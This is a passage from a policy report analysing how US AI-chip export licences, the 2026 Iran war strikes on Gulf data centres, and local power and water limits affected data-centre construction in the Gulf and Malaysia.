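Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain need licences on the same terms as Saudi Arabia, but none has a publicly announced approval like Humain's. They have also built much less. Alexander cites an industry count of about 1 GW of data centres in operation or under construction across the Gulf at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of that capacity and Qatar had 10%, which left little for Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman.

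Qatar has the most ambitious plans of the three. Its sovereign wealth fund launched a national AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025 and is working with the Canadian investor Brookfield on a $20 billion venture to fund AI infrastructure. That figure does not show how many megawatts Qatar will get. Qatar, like the UAE, signed a US-backed declaration on AI supply chains, according to Powers, but only the UAE has since received an exemption.

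Kuwait had no national AI strategy until 2024, despite having wealth similar to its neighbours'. Alexander attributes the differences between Gulf states partly to how much attention their leaders paid to AI. That would explain Kuwait's slow start better than a licence requirement that applied to all of them. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has instead invested in American data centres. In October 2025 it joined MGX and others in buying Aligned Data Centers, a US operator with 5 GW of capacity. The deal valued the company at $40 billion but does not by itself add any capacity in the United States.

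Amazon opened the Gulf's first hyperscale data centre in Bahrain in 2019 for ordinary cloud computing, four years before the AI chip controls reached the region. Amazon would now need a licence to add advanced AI chips there.

### Whether others can get the UAE's terms

The UAE is the first Arab country in group A:5, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026), and no other Gulf state had joined it by August 2026. Neither the Saudi nor the US government has announced a formal Saudi request for the same status. The US Commerce Department promised in November 2025 to keep supporting AI exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but it still requires licences for Saudi Arabia.

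Humain may be preparing to ask for an exemption. Mohammed Soliman, who works on AI infrastructure at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that the company was bringing in outside investors partly to get ready for an arrangement like G42's. Humain's fundraising does not prove that it expects an exemption, because PIF wants to spend less and Humain would therefore seek investors anyway.

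Saudi Arabia could make some of the UAE's arguments. It signed a defence agreement with the United States in November 2025, shortly before Humain received its licence, and Powers regards the Gulf's AI spending partly as payment for American protection. Saudi Arabia's links with China are a likely objection. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, has spoken publicly about using models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, according to Fortune. Running a Chinese model in Saudi Arabia does not give China any chips, but Aramco owns 49% of Humain, so American officials may want firm limits on who uses Humain's data centres.

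Humain's ownership would be another difficulty. BIS expects G42 to become a US company to keep its exemption, and Humain, which PIF and Aramco own, would have to change a great deal to meet a similar condition. It plans to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, but selling a minority stake would leave the Saudi state in control. Humain also needs more chips well before then, so it will probably have to seek at least its next licence as a Saudi company.

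## The Iran war and the cost of building in the Gulf

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, three months after G42 and Humain received their chip licences and four months before the UAE rule exempted G42 from needing one. Iranian strikes damaged data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. The fighting also made insurance and building materials more expensive and led Emirati officials to reconsider the layout of their largest campus. A Gulf project that fell behind in 2026 could have been delayed by the war, licensing or both.

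### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators on reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware). Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

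AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept apart so that services can continue if one group fails. The strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline at once. In Bahrain the damage eventually spread across several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

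Amazon warned in the first days that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Its Bahrain service was disrupted again later in March, while it was helping customers move to other regions (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

The attacks resumed in July after a ceasefire collapsed. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 21 July that they had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could verify this at the time (Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images later showed damage to two Amazon data centres, in Zallaq and Askar, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded four strikes between 18 and 24 July, two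 on the Zallaq site and two on a Bahraini telecom company's data centre that hosted AWS (中财网's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创*, 2026).

On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or copies. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months".

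Amazon had opened these regions in 2019 and 2022 for ordinary cloud computing. A strike on an AI data centre of the same size would probably cost far more, because AI chips are much more expensive than ordinary servers. Customers can back up their data in another country, but the owner can't keep 35,000 spare chips.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The location had not been public before.

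### The reported redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

That Reuters report, published on 11 September, drew on six people familiar with the project. Four of them said the planned ten-square-mile, 5 GW campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new plans also include drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

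Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and opening dates. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review", without confirming or denying a redesign.

The report is consistent with the continued construction in Abu Dhabi. Two of its sources said that the first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection, and that the rest would probably be spread out. The first phase is the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster, and Khazna has since finished its first two buildings. The redesign would therefore mainly affect the other 4 GW.

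Spreading the chips across several sites would make it harder for one attack to disable the whole project, but each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and guards. The loss in computing performance would depend on what the chips do. Chips training a single large model constantly exchange data, so developers want them close together. Chips that answer users' requests can work in separate buildings more easily, and the campus was meant partly for that kind of work.

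US export rules are unlikely to hinder dispersal. The July exemption depends on which company receives and uses the chips, so G42 could send them to any of its Emirati sites while the exemption lasts. Under the older validated end user programme, G42 would have needed American approval for each new location.

### What the war adds to the cost of a site

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy also ran their cost model with the war included. Before the war, a 100 MW data centre in the UAE was worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. The short-war case assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual insurance at 0.5% of capital costs, which together make the UAE data centre worth 1.7% less than the US one. The prolonged-war case assumes a one-year delay, a 20% rise in construction costs, and annual insurance at 1% of capital costs.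 The UAE data centre is then worth 7.8% less, and the UAE ranks sixth of the ten countries.

The delay does most of the work in the short-war case. The UAE loses 5.2 percentage points, or about $520 million on a site worth roughly $10 billion. The model puts the cost of a six-month delay to an American site at $353 million, about two-thirds of that. The remaining $170 million or so comes from insurance and construction. The second and third rows of this table are estimates made by separating the effects in this way:

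| Case | Value of a UAE site compared with a US site |
|---|---|
| Before the war | 3.5% higher |
| Higher construction and insurance costs only | About 1.8% higher |
| Six-month delay only | About equal |
| Short war, all three changes | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war, all three changes at the higher level | 7.8% lower |

The disadvantage in the short-war case is small. Rents 1% higher in the UAE would cancel it, because the model is very sensitive to revenue.

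The model's six-month delay may also be too long for projects already under way. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi slipped by only about three months. A three-month delay costs $178 million in the model, which would make costs in the two countries about equal after the other wartime costs are included. But builders had been working on that site since 2025, and a project that had not yet ordered its transformers and generators could be delayed for longer.

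The insurance assumption is much more doubtful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, and that insurers also reduced how much they would cover. If that is a yearly price, the rate is 5%, ten times the 0.5% that the model assumes in its short-war case. The model's rate is only about twice the price before the war.

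In the earlier example of a $4 billion data centre, full insurance at a premium of 0.5% costs $20 million a year and lowers the net present value from $930 million to about $860 million. At 5%, it costs $200 million a year. If that rate lasted all four years, the net present value would fall to about $220 million, and insurance would replace delay as the war's largest cost to the project.

The strikes allow a rough check on these prices. The UAE has between 35 and 58 operating data centres, according to industry counts cited by DW, the German broadcaster. Drones hit at least two of them in 2026, or 3 to 6%. If every hit destroyed the site, a 0.5% premium would cover the losses only if such a year happened no more than about once a decade. Many hits do less damage, but Iran chose its targets, so an American company near an air base probably faces a higher risk than the average owner.

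An owner can go without insurance, but then it bears the risk itself. Amazon could absorb the loss of a $4 billion site, while a developer that borrowed most of the money probably could not. The head of Constellation Energy, an American power company, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. (Constellation supplies data centres in the United States, so it gains if they are built there.)

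Physical protection looks cheaper. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimates that walls and protection for servers add 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). If that cost excludes the chips, protection would add $50 million to $70 million in the worked example. The estimate does not appear to cover air defences or underground construction, and panels may offer little protection against a cruise missile.

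In the model, shipping and staffing costs appear mostly as part of the delay and the higher price of construction. The war disrupted Jebel Ali and Fujairah, two of the UAE's main ports, and some developers changed their rules on working in person. One workforce analyst expected employers to add hazard pay. The UAE is more exposed than Saudi Arabia to a loss of skilled staff, because only about 15% of its AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's, according to figures cited by Just Security.

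### How companies and investors responded

The London company Pure Data Centre Group paused all its Middle East investments after a missile or drone damaged one of its facilities. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, told CNBC that nobody would "run into a burning building", according to *Drone Strikes on Data Centers Spook Big Tech, Halting Middle East Projects* (2026). The company has more than 1 GW in operation or development across Europe, the Middle East and Asia.

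State-backed companies kept building. Khazna added protection for workers at the height of the fighting and said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand. Such statements call for some caution, because DW cites evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian strikes. Satellite images of construction at the campus are better evidence that work continued, though they don't show how many customers have signed.

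Amazon also stayed in the region. Around the start of September it announced that it would provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first AI zone by 2028, and Microsoft confirmed that its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November. OpenAI has withdrawn from some other foreign Stargate sites but reported "good progress" in the UAE.

An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were going ahead and others were waiting. Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, but it can spend that money in other countries. Lenders have disclosed less about their terms. Humain received its first loans in November, eight months into the war, so lending for Gulf data centres had not stopped altogether.

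Early in the war, investors and analysts expected companies to store more data in Europe without abandoning the Gulf, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). The Middle East Institute went further and argued that Iran had failed to deter global investors, because the region's basic advantages were unchanged. Pure's pause shows that the attacks deterred at least one foreign developer. The institute's argument is stronger for sovereign wealth funds, which want data centres at home for reasons beyond financial return.

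### Separating the war from the licences

A data centre can open only when it has both power and chips:

Opening date = the later of (date the site has power) and (date the chips arrive)

A missing export licence delays the chips, while a war can delay both the chips and the building. If fighting holds up the building by six months, a licence that arrives up to six months late may not delay the project further. Adding the two delays together would therefore exaggerate their effect.

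| Period | Chip licences for G42 | War |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Approval for up to 35,000 chips | None |
| March to early July 2026 | The same approval | Strikes and disrupted ports, then a ceasefire |
| From 10 July 2026 | No licence needed until April 2027 | Ceasefire collapses and strikes resume |

The war cannot explain why G42 reported no deliveries in the three months after its November approval, though it could have added to the wait from March until the first batch arrived in May.

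The buildings did not need a chip licence, so the war or ordinary construction problems probably caused their three-month delay. The war seems to have caused the redesign. Emirati officials began their review soon after the first attacks and were still working on it in September, when G42 no longer needed a licence.

Ordinary cloud servers did not need AI chip licences, so Amazon's losses in Bahrain show the effect of the war separately from that of export controls. It is still unclear from those losses what Amazon would have built there if it could have imported AI chips freely.

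Renewed fighting made July 2026 a poorer test of the licences' effect on investment than it might have been. The UAE rule suddenly removed the licences for G42 and the main American companies, but the first July strike that ACLED recorded on a site hosting Amazon's services came only eight days after the rule took effect. If investment in the UAE failed to rise that summer, the fighting could have cancelled out the benefit of the exemption.

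Saudi Arabia, which still needs licences, is an imperfect comparison for the UAE. The war affected the whole region, but the reported strikes on data centres were in the UAE and Bahrain. If the UAE pulled further ahead despite the strikes, that would be some evidence that the exemption helped, although G42 also started with more experience and better-known tenants. Amazon's new commitment in Saudi Arabia suggests the opposite, because Amazon chose to expand where it needs a licence soon after the requirement ended for the UAE. However, the project is not due to open until 2028, so Amazon has plenty of time to apply.

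The war also influenced the licence decision. BIS cited the UAE's role in the fighting when it granted the exemption, so the conflict made it easier to import chips into Abu Dhabi as well as riskier to build there. Comparing the UAE before and after July would therefore mix the two effects, even if the strikes had stopped.

Khazna was preparing to start the next phase of the Abu Dhabi campus in December 2026, when neither G42 nor its main American partners needed licences. If that phase falls behind before April 2027, the war, finance or chip supply will be more likely causes than a missing licence.

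## Malaysia and its neighbours: growth before licences were required

Roughly 500 MW of new data centres opened in Johor in 2025, while G42 and Humain were still waiting for their first large deliveries of American chips. Until November 2026, most companies could send AI chips to Malaysia without a US licence. The US government had been threatening to require licences since the summer of 2025, so Johor is a test of whether the threat of controls alone deters investors.

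### Why Johor grew

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they used 7% of the city's electricity, as Chandler (2025) explains in *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*. Johor attracted $35 billion in investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

The halt explains the start of the boom better than its size. Singapore lifted it in January 2022, and Johor had only 94 MW in operation in 2023, less than a tenth of what it had by mid-2026. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised demand for computing worldwide. Singapore was approving data centres again by then, but only under sustainability conditions that AMRO thinks few hyperscalers would find economical.

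Being next to Singapore still mattered. In 2024 Johor had about 80% of Malaysia's capacity and the Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, had about 20%, although both have the same federal taxes and national electricity utility. Low building costs don't explain why developers chose Malaysia. The research firm Arizton estimates that building costs $8 million to $10 million per MW there and $6 million to $7 million in the Philippines, which has attracted much less investment (cited in Stan, 2026, *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031*).

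Electricity was a bigger attraction for companies leaving Singapore. In 2025, industrial users paid 6 to 9 US cents per kWh in Malaysia and 21 to 24 cents in Singapore. At a difference of 15 cents, a 100 MW site running at full power would save $131 million a year, five times the saving in the earlier example, where power was 3 cents cheaper.

Malaysia also connected data centres to the grid quickly. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), used to take about three years to connect one. A fast-track scheme launched in 2023 cut this to as little as 12 months, and TNB had completed 33 projects under it by March 2026, according to Newswav's *TNB's RM43 billion grid plan targets data centre growth*. If construction takes 22 months, the faster connection lets a data centre open 14 months earlier. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay reduced the value of an American site by $543 million,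 about as much as four years of the electricity saving.

The American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle invested in Johor, and so did the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. AMRO attributes part of Malaysia's appeal to its neutrality between the United States and China. US controls on China probably added to the demand, because from October 2022 a Chinese company could no longer freely import the best chips but could lawfully rent them in Malaysia. The AI boom began within weeks of those controls, so it is hard to say how much of Johor's growth the controls caused.

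### How much developers have built

The most consistent figures for Johor come from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reported by Yaacob (2026) in *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*. The consultancy counts a site as under construction once building work has begun and the operator has announced an opening date. Planned capacity is what an operator has committed to and announced, whether or not work has started. The table's 2024 figures come from another consultancy, Knight Frank, as compiled by AMRO. The approximate figures for late 2025 are derived from Cushman & Wakefield's published growth rates.

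| Period | Live in Johor | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 94 MW | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 397 MW | 899 MW, including planned sites | Included in previous column |
| Second half of 2025 | About 895 MW | 315 MW | About 2,090 MW |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | 602 MW | 2,486 MW |

Other counts differ widely, mostly for unfinished sites. *Malaysia's data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026* (Ong) reports that in April 2026 the property firm JLL put capacity under construction in Johor at 1,800 MW, three times Cushman & Wakefield's figure. *Johor leads Asia Pacific data centre pipeline* (EdgeProp.my) gives Knight Frank's pipeline for the state as 8,542 MW, nearly three times Cushman & Wakefield's. JLL may be counting a whole campus once work starts on its first building, and Knight Frank may include proposals at an earlier stage. The two consultancies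 that published live capacity for mid-2026 both put it at 1,110 MW.

JLL expected Malaysia's data centre capacity to grow from 1,025 MW at the end of 2025 to more than 2,000 MW at the end of 2026. That looks optimistic, since Johor, which has most of the country's capacity, added only a little over 212 MW in the first six months of 2026.

Electricity use helps check these figures, because an empty building draws very little. Malaysian data centres were using 1,054 MW in March 2026, up from 485 MW a year earlier, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia's utility demand*. The 2026 figure is close to JLL's count of live capacity at the end of 2025. Some of the electricity goes to cooling, but companies were clearly using most of the finished space. Cushman & Wakefield found that only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space was vacant.

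The largest well-documented campus is at Nusajaya in Johor and belongs to DayOne, a Singapore-based developer. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that it grew from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 240 MW in January 2026 and 473 MW in October. If the buildings are full, they hold as much computing power as 584,000 H100s, almost twelve times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for all of Malaysia. Epoch AI based these estimates mainly on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, so they are better evidence of finished buildings than of delivered chips. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

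Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Digital investment of all kinds came to at least 210.4 billion ringgit ($51.4 billion) in 2023 and 2024, according to government data cited in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. AMRO estimates that Malaysia captures only about 30% of the value added from building and equipping a data centre, because developers import most of the equipment. It puts the share at about 70% for running one, mainly through rent and utility bills. Malaysia would therefore lose most of its expected benefit if the data centres were built but the chips did not arrive.

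### The July 2025 draft rule

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, because it suspected that smugglers were sending chips through them to China. According to TechNode Global, the draft would have let companies headquartered in the United States and "a few dozen friendly nations" keep shipping without a licence for a few months after publication. The draft also included later exemptions to protect supply chains. No such rule took effect until November 2026, so for sixteen months investors knew that one might be introduced.

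New construction did not stop. Cushman & Wakefield's figures allow an estimate of how much began in the first half of 2026:

Construction started = increase in capacity under construction + capacity completed = (602 − 315) + 212 ≈ 500 MW

About a year after the draft became public, builders started more than twice as much as they finished, assuming that every completed building was already in the earlier count.

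Knight Frank's broader count also kept rising. The firm put Johor's capacity at all stages at 5.8 GW in the second quarter of 2025, just before the report about the draft, according to The Star's *Johor anchoring regional data centre boom* (2025). A year later, its live and pipeline figures totalled about 9.7 GW. If Knight Frank counted the same way both times, developers added more planned capacity in the year after the threat than in the year before it.

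Data centres' electricity use is a better measure than server imports of how many servers stayed in Malaysia and were running. Wiwynn and Supermicro make servers there, so chips can arrive for assembly and leave again inside finished machines. Electricity use rose by an average of about 120 MW a quarter during the rest of 2025 and by about 200 MW in the first quarter of 2026. The acceleration is consistent with the rush for chips that MIDF had predicted, but also with an ordinary opening schedule, because developers had started building many of these data centres well before July 2025. The figures include ordinary servers, which the draft would not have restricted.

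Land purchases and loans are better evidence about future sites, which the Diffusion Rule episode suggested are the easiest to deter. In the second quarter of 2026, data centre developers bought three large plots in Johor for a total of $254 million. In October, seven banks lent DayOne another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its Johor expansion, doubling the financing it had raised in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). The loan came a month before the licence requirement. The banks may have relied on DayOne's signed customers, or expected any rule to exempt them.

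Investors did not shift to nearby countries that the draft left out, either. In the first half of 2026, Southeast Asia had 2,382 MW under construction, including 1,039 MW in Malaysia and 859 MW in Thailand, the two countries named in the draft. Together they had 80% of the total. Singapore and Indonesia, which the draft reportedly did not cover, shared the rest with several other countries.

This evidence doesn't rule out that Johor would have grown even faster without the threat, because demand for AI computing was rising everywhere. Dedi Iskandar of the research firm datacenterHawk told Nikkei Asia that developers unsure of getting chips risked finishing buildings that nobody would rent. In 2025 the property companies UEM Sunrise and Logos dropped a 350 MW project in Johor a year after announcing it. They cited a change of business strategy, which could include worries about chips but isn't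 evidence of them.

The draft's design may explain why it had so little visible effect. Hyperscalers could expect to receive chips during the grace period and perhaps afterwards, and had a reason to finish their buildings sooner. Local companies had more to lose but were a smaller part of the market. US tariffs may even have helped Malaysia. One Malaysian contractor said in mid-2025 that they might lead clients to move more of their building plans there, according to TechNode Global.

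### Malaysia's permits and its trade deal with the United States

In July 2025 Malaysia introduced its own control, which requires companies to get a government permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. This makes smuggling riskier but places almost no burden on the owner of a genuine data centre, because it applies when chips leave Malaysia. The owner might need a permit to sell used chips abroad years later, or to move them to another country sooner.

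The permit also does not regulate who uses chips that stay in Malaysia. In November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about allegations that a local company had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said he could not see which law he would use to investigate a company that had bought chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He was considering a law that would make developers disclose who operates each site and how many chips they bring in. Within a week the government was investigating the company and had promised to review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

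The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 went further on paper, committing it to cooperate with American export controls. Simanjuntak (2026) argues in *Malaysia's gamble* that compliance could make it harder for the country to remain a neutral supplier to both sides. Data centre investors had a more immediate concern, which was whether cooperation would secure a supply of chips. Cooperation did not prevent the licence requirement that BIS imposed a year later, whereas the UAE's agreement with Washington eventually led to exemptions for named Emirati companies.

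Neither measure seems to have slowed construction. Capacity under construction in Johor nearly doubled in the six months after Malaysia signed the trade agreement. Buyers could still import chips as before, so they had little reason to change their plans. The measures may have reassured some investors that Washington would hold off, but the construction figures can't separate that effect from rising demand.

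### Power, water and local approvals

While the US government was threatening restrictions, Malaysian governments were rejecting projects for their own reasons. Johor rejected about 30% of applications between June and October 2024, mostly because developers had not shown that they would use resources sustainably, according to AMRO. That rate is higher than the 20% chance of refusal in the earlier licence example, but a refusal at this stage does much less damage because the developer has not yet spent money on a building.

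The federal government went further and effectively stopped approving data centres unrelated to AI in 2024. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim confirmed this in February 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Malaysia shifts from Singapore overflow hub to regional AI data centre powerhouse* (2026). The aim was to save land, power and water for the most valuable projects. The policy also left Malaysia more exposed to US controls, since ordinary servers don't need the licences that advanced AI chips do.

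These policies make approvals a poor measure of how investors reacted to Washington. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by November 2026, including sites already in operation, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). If approvals had grown more slowly, a water shortage could easily have been the cause.

Malaysia raised its electricity tariffs in July 2025, and AMRO expects data centres' bills to rise by 10 to 14%. At 7.5 US cents per kWh, a 100 MW site running at full power would pay $7 million to $9 million more a year. That is less than two days' rent for the site in the worked example, which earns $1.93 billion a year. Knight Frank estimates a far larger increase, of up to 120 million ringgit a year for a site of only 50 MW. That is nearly 7 US cents per kWh, which would roughly double the price,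 so the estimate probably includes more than the July increase. Even at that price, power would usually be cheaper than in Singapore.

By July 2026 the electricity utility TNB had agreed to supply 59 data centre projects with up to 8.3 GW, equal to almost two-fifths of the record peak demand in Peninsular Malaysia. TNB had finished connections for 36 of them, with a maximum demand of 4.5 GW, more than four times what data centres were using in March. Developers often reserve enough power for a whole campus and fill the campus over several years. Another 16 hyperscale applications were under review in May, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026).

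Reserving too much electricity is expensive. According to *Data centre demand to energise TNB growth*, every data centre has to pay for an agreed amount of electricity for its first five years, whether or not it uses it. In a chip shortage, an owner would therefore lose rent while still paying for power. If the contract covered 100 MW, the bill would be about $66 million a year at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

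TNB still promised in October 2026 to connect approved data centres within a year (The Star, *TNB pledges to connect approved data centres to the grid*, 2026). Keeping that promise will become harder if demand grows as forecast. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to make up about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (Hsiao, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, 2026). Some developers are looking for their own supply. DayOne and TNB are studying up to 1.5 GW of on-site generation for a planned data centre in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur (Telecompaper, *DayOne and TNB explore 1.5 GW on-site power supply*).

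**Water.** AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of data centre capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day. Malaysia has plenty of rain, but Johor lacks the treatment plants and pipes to deliver enough water to its data centres. In late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive types of data centre, which can use up to 50 million litres a day. It also began rejecting new applications that relied on liquid cooling and told developers to change their designs. Lee Ting Han, the state official who described the policy to Nikkei Asia, said the first of three new water supply facilities will open by June 2027.

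Taken literally, the cooling rule would conflict with federal policy. Nvidia's largest current systems need liquid cooling, so Johor would turn away AI clusters while the federal government refused almost everything else. Developers can probably satisfy both by recirculating water or using another water source. NTT plans a closed cooling circuit for its Johor site, and the Chinese operator ZDATA cools its data centre there with treated wastewater.

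Local opposition has also grown. In 2026 residents near a data centre complex in southern Johor held the first protests of their kind in Malaysia, and people living beside one building site complained of dust and breathing difficulties. Selangor now requires 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling. Cushman & Wakefield expects Johor's stricter standards to slow future approvals. For a developer with an American tenant, these limits were a more definite obstacle in 2025 and early 2026 than a US rule that might exempt the tenant.

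### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam

Singapore's market is still as large as Johor's, with 1,118 MW of live capacity in mid-2026, but it has much less room to grow. Its developers were expecting another round of permits in late 2025, according to W.Media's *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*. Singapore keeps the work that most needs fast connections, while customers with large AI clusters can rent in Johor and reach Singapore's cables over land.

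Thailand has become the main alternative to Malaysia, and Arizton expects it to be the region's fastest-growing market. An analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters in July 2026 that enquiries were increasing in Thailand and that developers were building larger campuses in the south. He expected tighter scrutiny in Malaysia to send more investment to its neighbours. Investment is moving to Thailand for local reasons, since the 2025 draft rule threatened Thailand as much as Malaysia. Thai developers may be building ahead of demand. About 23% of Bangkok's colocation space was vacant, compared with less than 1% in Johor.

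The Indonesian island of Batam hopes to repeat Johor's success. It is also close to Singapore and has a special economic zone with tax incentives. But AMRO notes that Indonesia has no single office for approving investments and that companies wait a long time for tax exemptions. Jakarta's colocation vacancy was above 20%, so a chip shortage was probably not what held the country back. Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines have gained some of the ordinary computing work that Malaysia no longer approves.

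Vietnam is the only one of the four countries to which exporters already needed licences to ship AI chips. It has built far less than Malaysia or Thailand. In mid-2026, all the Southeast Asian countries except Malaysia and Thailand had a combined 484 MW under construction, including Vietnam's share. The licence requirement may have contributed, but Indonesia also lagged without one. AMRO describes the investment rules in Vietnam and Indonesia as more fragmented than Malaysia's, which could explain much of the difference.

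### Whether Chinese chips have replaced American ones

In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and Huawei denied selling any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The announcement came within days of new BIS guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, so a Malaysian company that bought them might have faced action by the US government.

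If the project had gone ahead, its 3,000 Huawei chips would have replaced few American ones. Even if each needed as much power as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about 2.9 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, together they would use less than 9 MW, under 1% of what Malaysian data centres were using in March 2026. Nvidia had not left the Malaysian market, so the episode does not show that Huawei will take any market Nvidia leaves, although supporters of chip exports often cite it as a sign of this.

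The large projects whose hardware is known use American chips. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya campus runs on Nvidia's H100s and B300s. YTL, the Malaysian company building data centres for the country's own AI systems, also chose Nvidia and planned to open its first 20 MW in August 2025. Lee, the Johor official, told Nikkei Asia that access to Nvidia's chips would have a "profound effect" on whether the boom could last, which suggests he did not see Chinese chips as a ready substitute.

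Operators of Chinese-owned data centres rarely disclose what is inside them, so some of these centres may already use Chinese chips on a small scale. These operators have the strongest reason to switch to Chinese chips, because they need a US licence to buy Nvidia's, but until November 2026 they could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia instead.

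## The November 2026 rule and Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could use thousands of Nvidia chips in Johor that it could not have bought without a US licence. BIS controlled who bought a chip and where it went, but not who used it over a network. The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies. It also requires one for new chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

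### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

In a typical rental, a landlord such as DayOne supplied the building, electricity and cooling. A cloud company from Singapore or Malaysia bought the chips and installed them there, and a Chinese company rented the computing power. Nobody needed a licence, because the cloud company was not Chinese and BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia.

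Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, rented 18 MW from DayOne (*DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, 2026). That is enough for about 6,300 Blackwell chips. Speedmatrix also ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed sent chips on to China, which would have been illegal long before the November rule. Renting computing to Alibaba in Johor, however, was generally considered legal.

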